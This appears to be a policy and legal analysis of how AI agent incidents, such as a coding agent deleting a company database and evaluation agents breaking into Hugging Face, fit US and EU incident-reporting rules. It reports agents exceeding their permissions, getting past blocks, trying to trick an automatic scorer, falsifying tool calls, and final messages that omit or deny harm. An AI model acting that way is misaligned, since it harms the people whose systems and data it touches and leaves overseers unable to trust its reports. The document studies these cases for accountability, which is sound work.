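Early accounts of agent incidents often get some detail wrong. Wang and colleagues confirmed 168 of their 253 incident records as they stood and corrected 76. Another 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 conflicted with their sources. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model and would not have changed the basic story, though a wrong model name could send a report to the wrong company.

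The agent's account is less reliable. In the replications, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. An operator who relies on that message may not realise there is anything to report. The PocketOS agent did admit the deletion in its written apology, the subject of Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

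Readers of the same report can also disagree about whether there was an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-luna to relabel the 72 incidents with real harm without seeing the existing labels, and it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66 of them. Since most of these incidents had no attacker, two labellers would often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

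κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The labels matched on 66 of the 72 incidents, or about 92%. The reported κ of 0.68 implies that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance. This is fairly good agreement, and one of the researchers also read 30 incidents from the wider catalogue and agreed with all their labels. But only ten of the 72 incidents have an attacker, so six disagreements matter. GPT-5.6-luna had also settled disagreements over the original labels, so the check was not fully independent. The labellers worked from written records, and their agreement cannot show that those records were right.

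The reported cause of an incident can change after publication, as it did for a deletion at a Swedish television production. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware ran the claim under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. By 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI's role as disputed. On 19 October, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the show needed a new edit and its premiere moved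 to 2027.

Nobody disputed that the edited season was gone, so a report of lost data would have needed no correction, but an entry in a register of AI incidents would have had to be removed. TV4 has an interest in how the public sees the case, so a log of the commands run on the server would be stronger evidence than its statement.

### How METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to establish whether an attacker was involved, even when the responsible company cooperates. OpenAI's agents began the main attack on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. A week later, *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (Fadilpašić, 2026) accurately described a cyberattack powered by an AI agent, but did not settle whether a person was behind the agent. By 22 July, OpenAI had acknowledged that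 its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published much stronger evidence on 26 August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Their agreed questions covered the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation. The answers nearly settle whether an outsider had directed the agents, although that was not one of the agreed questions.

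The investigators found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Under the instructions, each agent had to use one particular flaw in a target program and would fail if it used another method. None of these tasks called for an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

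The agents also received instructions through their message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent issued roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. In principle, a person posing as an agent could have posted there too. The investigators took 100 random messages and searched about 1,300 agent transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They did this to measure how complete their data were, but the result also makes a human author unlikely.

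The transcripts also show a motive that does not involve an attacker. Agents given impossible tasks tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published the following week. METR concluded that learning about the scorer was probably the more important motive. OpenAI later described the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations.

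This evidence has gaps. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the record showed one command while the system ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. However, the investigators may have missed subtler cases. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and some messages had gone through other channels.

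The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it indicates otherwise in the report.

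Even so, the prompts, the traced messages and the reasoning together make it very unlikely that a person directed the agents against Hugging Face. This evidence was published more than six weeks after the main attack began. Hugging Face could not have reached the same finding from its own servers, because OpenAI held the prompts and transcripts.

### Naming a cause on the first day

If a form had required a cause immediately, someone relying on the first accounts could in good faith have recorded the Hugging Face intrusion as an outsider's attack and the Swedish deletion as an agent's mistake. The cause was easier to identify at PocketOS because Crane could see what the agent had done in its session. But he could not have ruled out text planted by an attacker without checking everything the agent had read.

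At the start, an incident's effects and the systems it touched are usually clearer than its cause. A form could require those facts first, let the reporter mark an agent's involvement as suspected or confirmed, and accept "unknown" as a cause. It should also distinguish "no attacker found so far" from "attacker ruled out" and ask which records support the answer, since an organisation that has checked nothing can truthfully say it has found no attacker. Reporters would need to be able to correct the entry later, and to preserve the agent's logs from the day of the first report, or the cause may never be established.

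Accepting "unknown" as an answer does not help if the duty to report depends on malice. An organisation that cannot yet tell an attack from an accident would not know whether it had to file the form. A rule that depends only on the incident's effect avoids this problem.

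## Whether an agent's mistake is an incident under US cybersecurity law

The main US definitions of a cybersecurity incident depend on what happened to the data or system, and usually on whether whoever caused it had the authority to. They do not require malice, so an organisation can apply them before it knows whether there was an attacker. If an agent breaks into another organisation's system, the break-in fits these definitions fairly easily. It is harder to decide whether they cover an agent deleting its own operator's database, because the operator gave the agent the access it used.

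An event can fit a definition of an incident without anyone having to report it, because reporting duties add their own conditions, such as the kind of organisation affected and the severity of the harm.

### The federal definition

The basic definition of an incident comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which covers information security at federal agencies. The definition, at 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2), has two tests, and an event that meets either one is an incident.

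The first limb, the jeopardy limb, covers an occurrence that puts information or an information system in actual or imminent danger of losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability, provided that this happens "without lawful authority". The second, the policy limb, covers an occurrence that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies".

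Neither limb refers to an attacker or to anyone's intentions. The policy limb also does not require harm, so an agent's failed attempt at a forbidden deletion could still meet it.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide from the US standards agency NIST, quotes both parts of the definition of an incident. But all seven of its examples describe something an attacker does, such as deploying ransomware. The guide also distinguishes adverse events, which have a bad consequence whatever the cause and include power failures, from adverse cybersecurity events, and covers only the second kind. A security team could easily conclude that a coding agent's mistake, like a power failure, is outside the guide's scope, although the definition doesn't exclude such mistakes.

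Private organisations can choose whether to follow the NIST guide, but its definition also applies to some of them through government contracts. The Department of Homeland Security's procurement rules repeat both parts of it in *3004.470-2 Definitions*. More contractors may soon have to report breaches. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes pending rules that would give companies 72 hours to report a breach if they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret.

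### Authority when the credential is valid

The PocketOS deletion clearly harmed the data's availability and its integrity, which NIST defines to include guarding against improper destruction. It is uncertain whether the agent acted "without lawful authority" when it used a genuine token that its operator had created.

On a narrow reading, the agent did not act "without lawful authority". PocketOS was entitled to delete its own database, and the agent was PocketOS's tool, so the deletion was legally PocketOS's own act. If a company accidentally wipes its own data with a faulty script, nobody has unlawfully interfered with its systems. The word "lawful" supports this reading, since software does not normally break the law by ignoring an instruction. The phrase would then mainly separate intruders from people with a legal right to act, such as police with a warrant.

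On a broader reading, authority means permission for the specific action. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and his project's rules prohibited destructive commands. The agent therefore had no permission to delete the database, just as an employee with a valid password would have had none under the same rules.

A proposed rule from 2024 offers some support for the broader reading. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which collects cyber incident reports for the US government, wrote the rule for critical infrastructure and used the same phrase. CISA relies on NIST's definition of unauthorised access, which depends on whether a person has permission and doesn't mention credentials. In one of CISA's examples, someone gets into a system with stolen credentials. CISA treats the entry as unauthorised even though the system would accept the credentials.

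So a valid credential does not prove authority. But a credential thief is an outsider, and the PocketOS agent was working for the owner. A closer comparison is an employee who uses a valid login to wipe their employer's database in revenge. Few people would say that this employee had lawful authority, but a defender of the narrow reading can reply that sabotage is a crime and an agent's mistake is not. The disagreement is then about whether the law's limits or the owner's limits count. The broader reading seems better for a rule about information security, because security controls normally enforce the owner's limits. Still, the wording also allows the narrow reading.

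Even on the broader reading, some mistakes remain authorised. The agent in OpenAI's system card clearly exceeded its permission, because it was allowed to delete three named virtual machines and deleted three others. Anthropic's Cowork agent is a harder case. Its user asked it to reorganise documents, and it copied empty iCloud placeholders, then deleted the originals. Moving files normally involves deleting the originals after copying them, so the agent arguably had permission and did the job badly.

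If a user approves an agent's destructive command without reading it properly, the agent has permission to run it, so the jeopardy part of the definition may not apply. The same loss of data could then be an incident at a company that lets its agents run unattended but not at one that makes staff approve each step.

### Whether breaking a code freeze is enough

The part of the definition that covers policy violations avoids part of this problem because it omits the words "without lawful authority". It requires only a violation, and the Replit agent plainly violated a code freeze. But it is unclear whether a code freeze is a security policy or procedure.

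Whether breaking a freeze on changes counts as a policy violation depends on why the freeze exists and where the organisation has written it down. Many organisations control changes to live systems as part of their security procedures, because a careless change can break a system or expose its data. If a freeze is one of those controls, breaking it meets the part of the definition that covers policy violations, even if no records are lost. A freeze that a manager announces to keep a product launch on schedule looks more like a business rule. At SaaStr, the user had declared the freeze and repeated it to the agent, which makes it closer to an instruction than to a policy. The case for a policy violation is stronger at PocketOS, because its project had a rule against destructive commands.

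The definition applies to an "occurrence" that constitutes a violation and does not require a person to commit it, so an agent's action could qualify even though policies bind staff and an agent is not a member of staff. An organisation can remove the doubt by stating in its policy that no automated process may delete production data without approval.

The policy limb could even cover something like the egg purchase. No security policy bound Fowler, a private customer testing a product at home. But if a federal agency's acceptable use policy prohibited agents from buying anything without approval, an unapproved egg purchase by the agency's agent would be an incident, even though no data or system was harmed.

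Whether an agent's mistake counts as an incident therefore depends heavily on the agency's written rules. An agency with detailed rules for its agents will have more incidents on record than one with no rules, even if their agents behave identically. This part of the definition also has no severity test, so a trivial breach of an acceptable use policy counts as much as the loss of a database. It works well for getting agent mistakes into an organisation's internal records, but poorly for comparing organisations.

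### A definition written for AI systems

One prominent definition covers fewer of these events, even though it was designed for AI. It comes from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between CISA and industry. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for a NIST workshop, quotes it as a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident.

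The quoted definition keeps the clause on jeopardy, including the words "without lawful authority", but omits the clause on policy violations. If an agent broke a code freeze, that would therefore matter only as evidence that the agent lacked authority.

The definition also requires that the jeopardy be to an AI system, to other systems it has "enabled and/or created", or to the data these systems hold. The PocketOS database does not fit easily, because the agent had not created it and it could run without the agent. Reading "enabled" to cover any system that an agent can control would stretch the word beyond its ordinary meaning. The SaaStr database fits better, because it was part of software that the customer was using Replit's agent to build.

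The Medicare portal fits the definition written specifically for AI worst, because it was an independent government website that OpenAI's agent neither enabled nor created. The intrusion therefore seems to fall outside that definition, even though it easily meets the federal one.

Raunak and Cihon place this definition under the heading "AI Under Attack", a category they describe as adversarial compromise. They put malfunctions in a separate category, AI-induced incidents. Although the quoted definition does not require an attacker, the category they place it in does. Anyone sorting events by these categories would classify all three example events as AI-induced incidents before considering the question of authority.

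### The reporting law for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would extend mandatory reporting to organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy and healthcare. The act, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires a covered organisation to report a sufficiently serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred.

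CIRCIA defines a cyber incident more narrowly than FISMA defines an incident. It covers only events that jeopardize information or information systems, not violations of law or policy alone, and it excludes jeopardy that is imminent but not actual. An agent that breaks a code freeze without doing damage therefore causes no cyber incident under CIRCIA. If Railway's 48-hour delay had stopped the PocketOS deletion from taking effect, that event would probably have been excluded too.

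A report is due only if the incident is "substantial". In its proposed rule, CISA gives four kinds of impact, any of which is enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems
- disruption of the organisation's ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised hosting provider or supply chain

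CISA adds that these impacts count "regardless of cause". The phrase applies only to something that is already a cyber incident, which requires a lack of lawful authority, so it does not settle whether accidents are included. The causes CISA lists, such as ransomware and compromised suppliers, are also usually associated with attacks, although CISA states that the list is not complete.

The PocketOS case would easily pass the impact test. CISA would not normally expect a report about a public website that is down for a few minutes, but the car-rental businesses spent a weekend without their recent bookings. NIST defines a disruption as an unplanned event that leaves a system inoperable for a length of time. CISA also quotes this definition, which does not require an attacker.

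The Medicare access was clearly unauthorised, but it lasted about an hour, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal information or credentials. CISA's examples of a substantial loss of confidentiality include persistent access by an outsider, a large data breach and brief access to especially valuable systems. None of these fits the Medicare access well. Unauthorised access alone is enough only if it comes through a compromised provider or supplier, and this agent exploited a flaw in the portal's own server. A US organisation with the same intrusion might therefore not have to report it.

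#### The exception for good-faith requests

The act excludes a cyber incident that an entity causes in good faith "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator" of the system. An obvious example is when a company hires someone to test its security by breaking into its network.

This exception supports the broader reading of authority because it suggests that someone can be working for the owner and still act without authority. If a request from the owner always supplied lawful authority, there would be no cyber incident for Congress to exclude.

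The exception could also exclude many agent mistakes from the law, depending on whether the owner must have requested the overall task or the harmful act itself. PocketOS requested routine work and the agent caused the deletion while doing it, so the exception may apply if requesting the task is enough. It does not apply if the owner must have requested the harmful act, because nobody asked the agent to delete a database. The word "specific" favours the second interpretation. It would also be strange for a request to fix a login problem in a test environment to excuse the destruction of live data.

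It is also unclear whether the exception can apply to software, because it refers to an "entity" acting in good faith and an AI agent is not a legal person. A lawyer could argue that the relevant entity is the company supplying the agent. The exception would not cover the Medicare access either way, because Services Australia had requested nothing.

#### A duty that has not begun

CIRCIA's reporting duty takes effect only on the dates set by CISA's final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. CISA held public meetings in June 2026, where participants asked it to narrow the rule and warned that the agency would receive too many unimportant reports. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) expect the requirements to remain broadly similar. They report that CISA asked critics for more precise wording but did not promise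 changes.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Fein and colleagues note that such a review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

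Others can report voluntarily, but CISA's form seems poorly suited to an agent's mistake. A version introduced on 9 November has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. It describes activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for classifying what adversaries do. An agent that deletes its operator's database is closest to an insider threat, but that label could suggest a disloyal employee.

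CIRCIA also focuses on attackers. Its reports must cover, where applicable, the tactics used to carry out the incident and the identity of those responsible. CISA must also brief congressional leaders each month on trends in reported incidents, including the methods that malicious actors commonly use. The phrase "where applicable" would let a company leave the attacker's details blank, but anyone looking for patterns in agent mistakes would have to find them in free text.

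The act also requires an organisation to preserve relevant data and to send a further report if substantial new or different information emerges. Both requirements would help when the cause of an event is uncertain. A company could report a deletion within 72 hours and later add that an agent, rather than an outsider, had caused it.

### The SEC's statement about accidents

The clearest US statement about accidents comes from financial regulation. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that makes public companies tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. The rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This covers systems the company uses but does not own, such as a database hosted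 by another company.

When the SEC proposed this definition, one commenter asked whether it included chance technology outages with no malicious actor. In the release that accompanied the final rule, the SEC answered that, in general, "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", and that an accident may be a cybersecurity incident even without confirmed malicious activity.

The SEC's only example involves customer data that a company accidentally exposes, allowing unauthorised access. That access is an obvious unauthorised act, separate from the company's mistake. When an agent deletes its operator's data, there is no such act apart from the mistake. A cautious lawyer could therefore argue that the SEC was thinking only of accidents that give outsiders access.

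That argument is fairly weak. The SEC stated the principle about accidents before giving the example and did not limit it to secrecy. The definition includes availability, and the commenter had asked about outages. An agent's deletion of a production database is therefore probably an unauthorised occurrence under the SEC's definition, even if the agent had a valid token. However, the words "in general" and "may" leave some room for exceptions, and the statement appears in the SEC's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself.

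The SEC's view also cannot settle what "without lawful authority" means in FISMA or CIRCIA, because its definition is worded differently and the SEC noted that regulators adopt definitions to suit their own purposes. However, the SEC also observed that its definition was already similar to CIRCIA's and NIST's, so its view supports reading those definitions broadly.

Most agent mistakes would fail the SEC's next test, which is materiality. A company has to disclose an incident only if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The SEC's definition of an incident includes a series of related unauthorised occurrences, so several small mistakes by one agent could be material together.

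A company must file a public notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, not of the incident itself, as lawyers writing on JD Supra point out. It must decide on materiality without unreasonable delay, and another article on JD Supra notes that an ongoing investigation does not justify late reporting. Because accidents count as incidents, the company does not have to establish whether there was an attacker before it files.

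A company other than the agent's operator can also have a duty to disclose. If a public car-rental company relied on PocketOS's software, that software would be among the systems it "used". The deletion might then be material to the rental company, even if PocketOS had no public shareholders and no duty to disclose it.

### Who would have to report the three events

No one had to report any of the three events to CISA, because PocketOS is a private business, Fowler was a private customer and Services Australia belongs to another government. To compare the definitions, this section assumes that each event had happened to an organisation covered by each rule.

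| Text | PocketOS deletion | Egg purchase | Medicare access | Who must report in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal definition (FISMA) | Probably an incident | Only if it broke a relevant policy | An incident | Federal civilian agencies, to CISA |
| JCDC wording | Doubtful, as the database was not part of the AI system | Not an incident | Probably not an incident | Nobody under this definition alone |
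| CIRCIA and CISA's proposed rule | Serious enough, but authority is arguable | Not an incident | An incident, but probably not substantial | Nobody yet |
| SEC rule | Probably an incident, reportable if material | Not an incident | An incident for the portal's owner, reportable if material | Public companies, to investors |

The egg purchase would fail most of these tests even if it had cost a thousand times as much. Nelson and colleagues' list of examples includes financial fraud in which the attacker first compromises a user's account, whereas Fowler had logged the agent in himself. Nelson and colleagues also give an application's response to a transaction request as an example of an ordinary computing event, which fairly describes what Instacart's system did.

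The Medicare access is easy to classify from the portal owner's side. The owner had given the agent no permission, and the agent had got past repeated blocks. The classification would not depend on the agent's instructions or OpenAI's intentions.

The same access may not count as an incident for the agent's developer. CIRCIA applies to an incident that a covered organisation experiences, and the proposed impacts are all on that organisation's own systems, operations or data. The SEC's definition likewise covers harm to a company's own systems. A developer whose agent enters somebody else's server would therefore not have to report the intrusion under either rule, unless it also harmed the developer's own systems. Yet the developer has the agent's logs, and the victim may not know about the intrusion.

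CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period would not start until the victim reasonably believed that a covered incident had occurred. Services Australia could not have believed this during the 83 days before OpenAI's email. Even after the email, it would be debatable when the period started, because OpenAI had reported the intrusion as a vulnerability.

In a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the operator is also the victim, so it usually learns of the loss quickly and has at least some of the records. But it also wrote the agent's instructions and chose its permissions, so it controls the main evidence of what the agent was authorized to do. An operator that preferred not to report could argue that the token's unrestricted access gave the agent authority to delete the database. Crane's written rule against destructive commands would be strong evidence against this, but many operators will have no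 such rule.

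## European incident rules that do not require an attacker

US law leaves open whether an agent acts without authority when it uses its operator's own token. This question mostly does not arise under the main European definitions, which depend on what happened to data or a service rather than on the agent's authority. Four EU laws could cover an agent's mistake. NIS2, a directive that each member state puts into national law, covers cybersecurity in important sectors. DORA covers the digital resilience of financial firms, the GDPR covers personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products.

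Accidents can count as incidents under all four sets of rules, although some of the detailed rules set a lower threshold for attacks. When an agent's mistake does not have to be reported, it is usually for another reason, such as the size of the firm or the kind of data lost.

| Law | Reportable event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadlines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An event that compromises data or services | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, to a national cyber response team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, actual or possible |
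| DORA | An event the firm did not plan that compromises its systems and harms data or services | Financial firms, to their supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major (at most 24 hours after learning of it), then 72 hours, then a month | "Major", under set criteria |
| GDPR | Accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data | The organisation that controls the data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
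| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting a product's security, or an actively exploited vulnerability | The product's manufacturer, to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month (for a vulnerability, 14 days after a fix is available) | "Severe", or evidence of exploitation |

### NIS2 and the size of the firm

Article 6 of NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that depend on network and information systems. The early warning, due within 24 hours, must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that an incident does not have to be an attack.

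The PocketOS deletion easily fits this definition, but a small European firm like it would probably have no duty to report it. NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized or larger organisations in listed sectors. A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Cloud computing is a listed sector and can include software delivered over the internet, so PocketOS might be in a listed sector but too small to be covered. It could still report voluntarily under Article 30, which also covers near misses.

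With 60 staff, the same firm would probably have had to send an early warning by the Saturday. Under a 2024 implementing regulation, a cloud provider's incident is significant if the service is completely down for more than 30 minutes, or if more than 5% of its EU users (or a million, whichever is fewer) have limited access for over an hour. PocketOS's customers spent a weekend without their recent bookings.

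Railway, which hosted the data, would probably not have reached these thresholds, because the deletion affected only one customer. But whether a provider must report an incident can depend on malice, even though the definition of an incident does not require it. The regulation sets no minimum number of users when a cloud provider suspects that a malicious action compromised the integrity of its data. If a thief had used Crane's token to delete the same volume, Railway might well have had to report it.

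The Medicare access would be an incident for a European agency too, since the agent read non-public files. NIS2 covers central government bodies whatever their size. The access caused no disruption, but NIS2 also counts disruption that an incident was "capable of causing", and an agent that can run instructions on a server could plausibly cause a lot of disruption. The agency would have a stronger reason to report than under the proposed US rule for critical infrastructure. But its 24 hours to report would start only when it became aware of the incident, and Services Australia heard nothing for 83 days. NIS2 would not make OpenAI report the access, because the incident did not compromise OpenAI's own services.

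The egg purchase is slightly closer to an incident under European law than under US law because the European definition also covers authenticity, which roughly means that data come from where they appear to come from. Instacart received an order that seemed to be Fowler's, although he had not placed it. But he had logged the agent in himself, so the order did come from a program acting for him. The argument makes no practical difference because a $31.43 order is far below any threshold in NIS2.

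### DORA and events the firm did not plan

DORA defines an ICT-related incident as one or more linked events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromise the security of its systems and harm its data or services. If a bank's agent deleted a production database during a planned repair of a login problem, the bank would not have planned the deletion. The deletion would be an incident even if the agent had a valid token and no written rule prohibited it.

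An employee's approval probably would not change this. If someone clicks "yes" on a destructive command without reading it, the bank has hardly planned the loss, even though it permitted the command. "Unplanned" more naturally excludes events such as scheduled maintenance. DORA therefore avoids a weakness of the US federal definition, which may not cover an approved mistake.

DORA requires reports only for major incidents. Under its classification rules, a major incident normally has to affect critical services and meet at least two further criteria, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's clients, causing more than two hours of downtime for a critical function, or costing more than €100,000. A deletion like the one at PocketOS could easily meet several of these criteria if it happened at a bank.

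The threshold is again lower for malicious incidents. An incident can be major without meeting a second criterion if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss. A bank that found an unknown agent in its systems would probably assume malice and report the access. If it later learned that nobody had intended the intrusion, it could reclassify the incident as non-major, and statistics on major incidents might then omit it.

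DORA's main limit is that it covers only financial companies, such as banks, insurers and payment firms. These companies must report incidents even when the failure starts with a technology supplier. PocketOS would have no duty to report under DORA. Fowler's card issuer would not have to report the egg payment either, because its systems processed it as intended. Payment rules would determine whether Fowler could get his money back.

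### The GDPR and whose data the agent deleted

The GDPR has the widest coverage of the four laws because it applies in every sector and has no general exemption for small firms. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The draft form from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national authorities, lists accidental destruction of personal data as a breach of availability. An agent that deletes customer records can therefore cause a breach even if nobody outside the company sees them.

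PocketOS and its customers would have different duties. The car-rental businesses are controllers because they decide why and how to use their renters' data, and PocketOS is a processor because it handles the data for them. PocketOS would have to inform each business of the breach without undue delay, and each business would then decide whether to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. PocketOS would itself have to notify the authority only about personal data that it controls, such as details of its customers' staff.

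One deletion could therefore lead to many reports from small rental businesses, or to none. A controller does not have to notify if the breach is unlikely to create a risk to people. In the EDPB's guidelines, a hospital that temporarily cannot reach critical patient data could put people at risk, but a media company that cannot send newsletters for a few hours probably does not. Car bookings that disappear for a weekend are somewhere between these examples, so businesses could reasonably reach different conclusions.

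Even then, each controller must document the breach internally, and the authority can ask to see the record. So under the GDPR, a PocketOS-like deletion would nearly always result in a written record, though often nobody outside the company would read it.

These duties fall on whoever uses the agent, who may not be the developer of its model. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, wrote its guidance *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026) for the controllers and processors that decide to use agents.

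The GDPR does not apply to non-personal data, however large the loss. An agent that deletes only source code causes no personal data breach. According to OpenAI, the agent that entered the Medicare portal did not cause one either, since OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information. The egg purchase also seems not to be a breach, because nobody lost Fowler's data or saw it without permission. The GDPR also excludes purely personal activity, so a private user whose assistant deletes their own emails has no duty to report it.

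### The Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer's duty

Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. It applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include apps and computer programs as well as devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The company that sells an AI agent may therefore have to report even if it lost nothing itself.

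If a case like PocketOS occurred in Europe, the manufacturer would be Cursor's maker, which sells the coding tool under its own name. Anthropic, which supplied the model, would be the manufacturer only of products it sells itself, such as Claude Code. It is less clear whether the act covers Operator, which ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers, because the act does not generally cover standalone web services.

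The manufacturer must report an incident that affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It must also report one that leads, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The PocketOS deletion arguably meets the first condition, because Cursor's documentation described protection against destructive commands and that protection failed.

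The counterargument is that Cursor's own security remained intact. The lost data were at Railway, and the agent reached them with a token it had found, so no flaw in Cursor let anyone in. This reading fits better with a law about the security of products, but the wording does not limit protection to data held inside the product. The duty is less than three months old, so there is little practice to settle the point. It would in any case apply only once the manufacturer learned of the incident, and Cursor's maker might have learned of this one from Crane's post.

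The act also covers actively exploited vulnerabilities, but this part requires an attacker. It defines such a vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission. Suppose the flaw in the Medicare portal had been in a commercial product sold in Europe. An agent exploited it without permission, but as far as the public record shows, nobody wanted the break-in. The manufacturer could argue that there was no malicious actor and so no actively exploited vulnerability to report. It might still have to report a severe incident, since that category does not depend on malice.

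### The Spanish case

On 14 September 2026, the AEPD announced the first notification it had received of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for vulnerabilities on its own, found one, and used it to change personal data and open invoices.

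The AEPD reports on its page that a third party apparently used the agent to link several stages of an attack. It applies the word "autonomous" to the way the agent looked for vulnerabilities, which is compatible with a person having chosen the target. Some press accounts could give the impression that nobody was behind the breach. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, described a breach blamed on an agent "acting on its own".

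The Spanish case is therefore probably an attack and should not count as an agent incident without an attacker. The AEPD is cautious because its information comes from the affected organisation's notification and still needs analysis. Such an organisation can usually see an agent's requests but not the instructions behind them, a problem Hugging Face also had in July.

The case shows that the GDPR can bring an agent's actions to a regulator's attention. Agents may also have caused notified breaches in Spain before September. Whoever reported an earlier agent's mistake could have described it as a deletion or a technical fault, and the AEPD would have had no reason to count it as an AI case unless somebody had mentioned the agent.

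### Finding the agent in a filed report

The EDPB's draft of a common breach form, *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), is well suited to accidents whose cause is uncertain. An organisation can file an incomplete notification and later amend or withdraw it. It can classify the cause as internal or external and as malicious or non-malicious, or answer "to be determined" or "unknown".

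The form is less useful for identifying incidents that involve AI agents. It has 25 options for the nature of the incident, including "personal data deleted/destroyed", "technical malfunction" and "abuse of access privileges by employee", but none mentions AI. A firm in PocketOS's position would probably select deletion and an internal, non-malicious cause, as it would if an engineer had typed the wrong command. A car-rental business reporting the same event might call the cause external, because the agent belonged to its supplier.

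A reporter could mention the agent in the form's free-text fields, which are for describing the incident, its root cause if possible, and the software involved. The reporter would do so only if they knew about the agent and thought it worth including. A rental business would know only if PocketOS had told it.

The Cyber Resilience Act reporting form has a similar gap. According to the field list from ENISA (2026), a manufacturer reporting a severe incident must say within 24 hours whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and it may answer "unknown". The final report must give the likely type of threat or root cause in at most 255 characters. A manufacturer could write "AI agent ran a deletion command" there, but the form has no field that would let a reader search for such cases.

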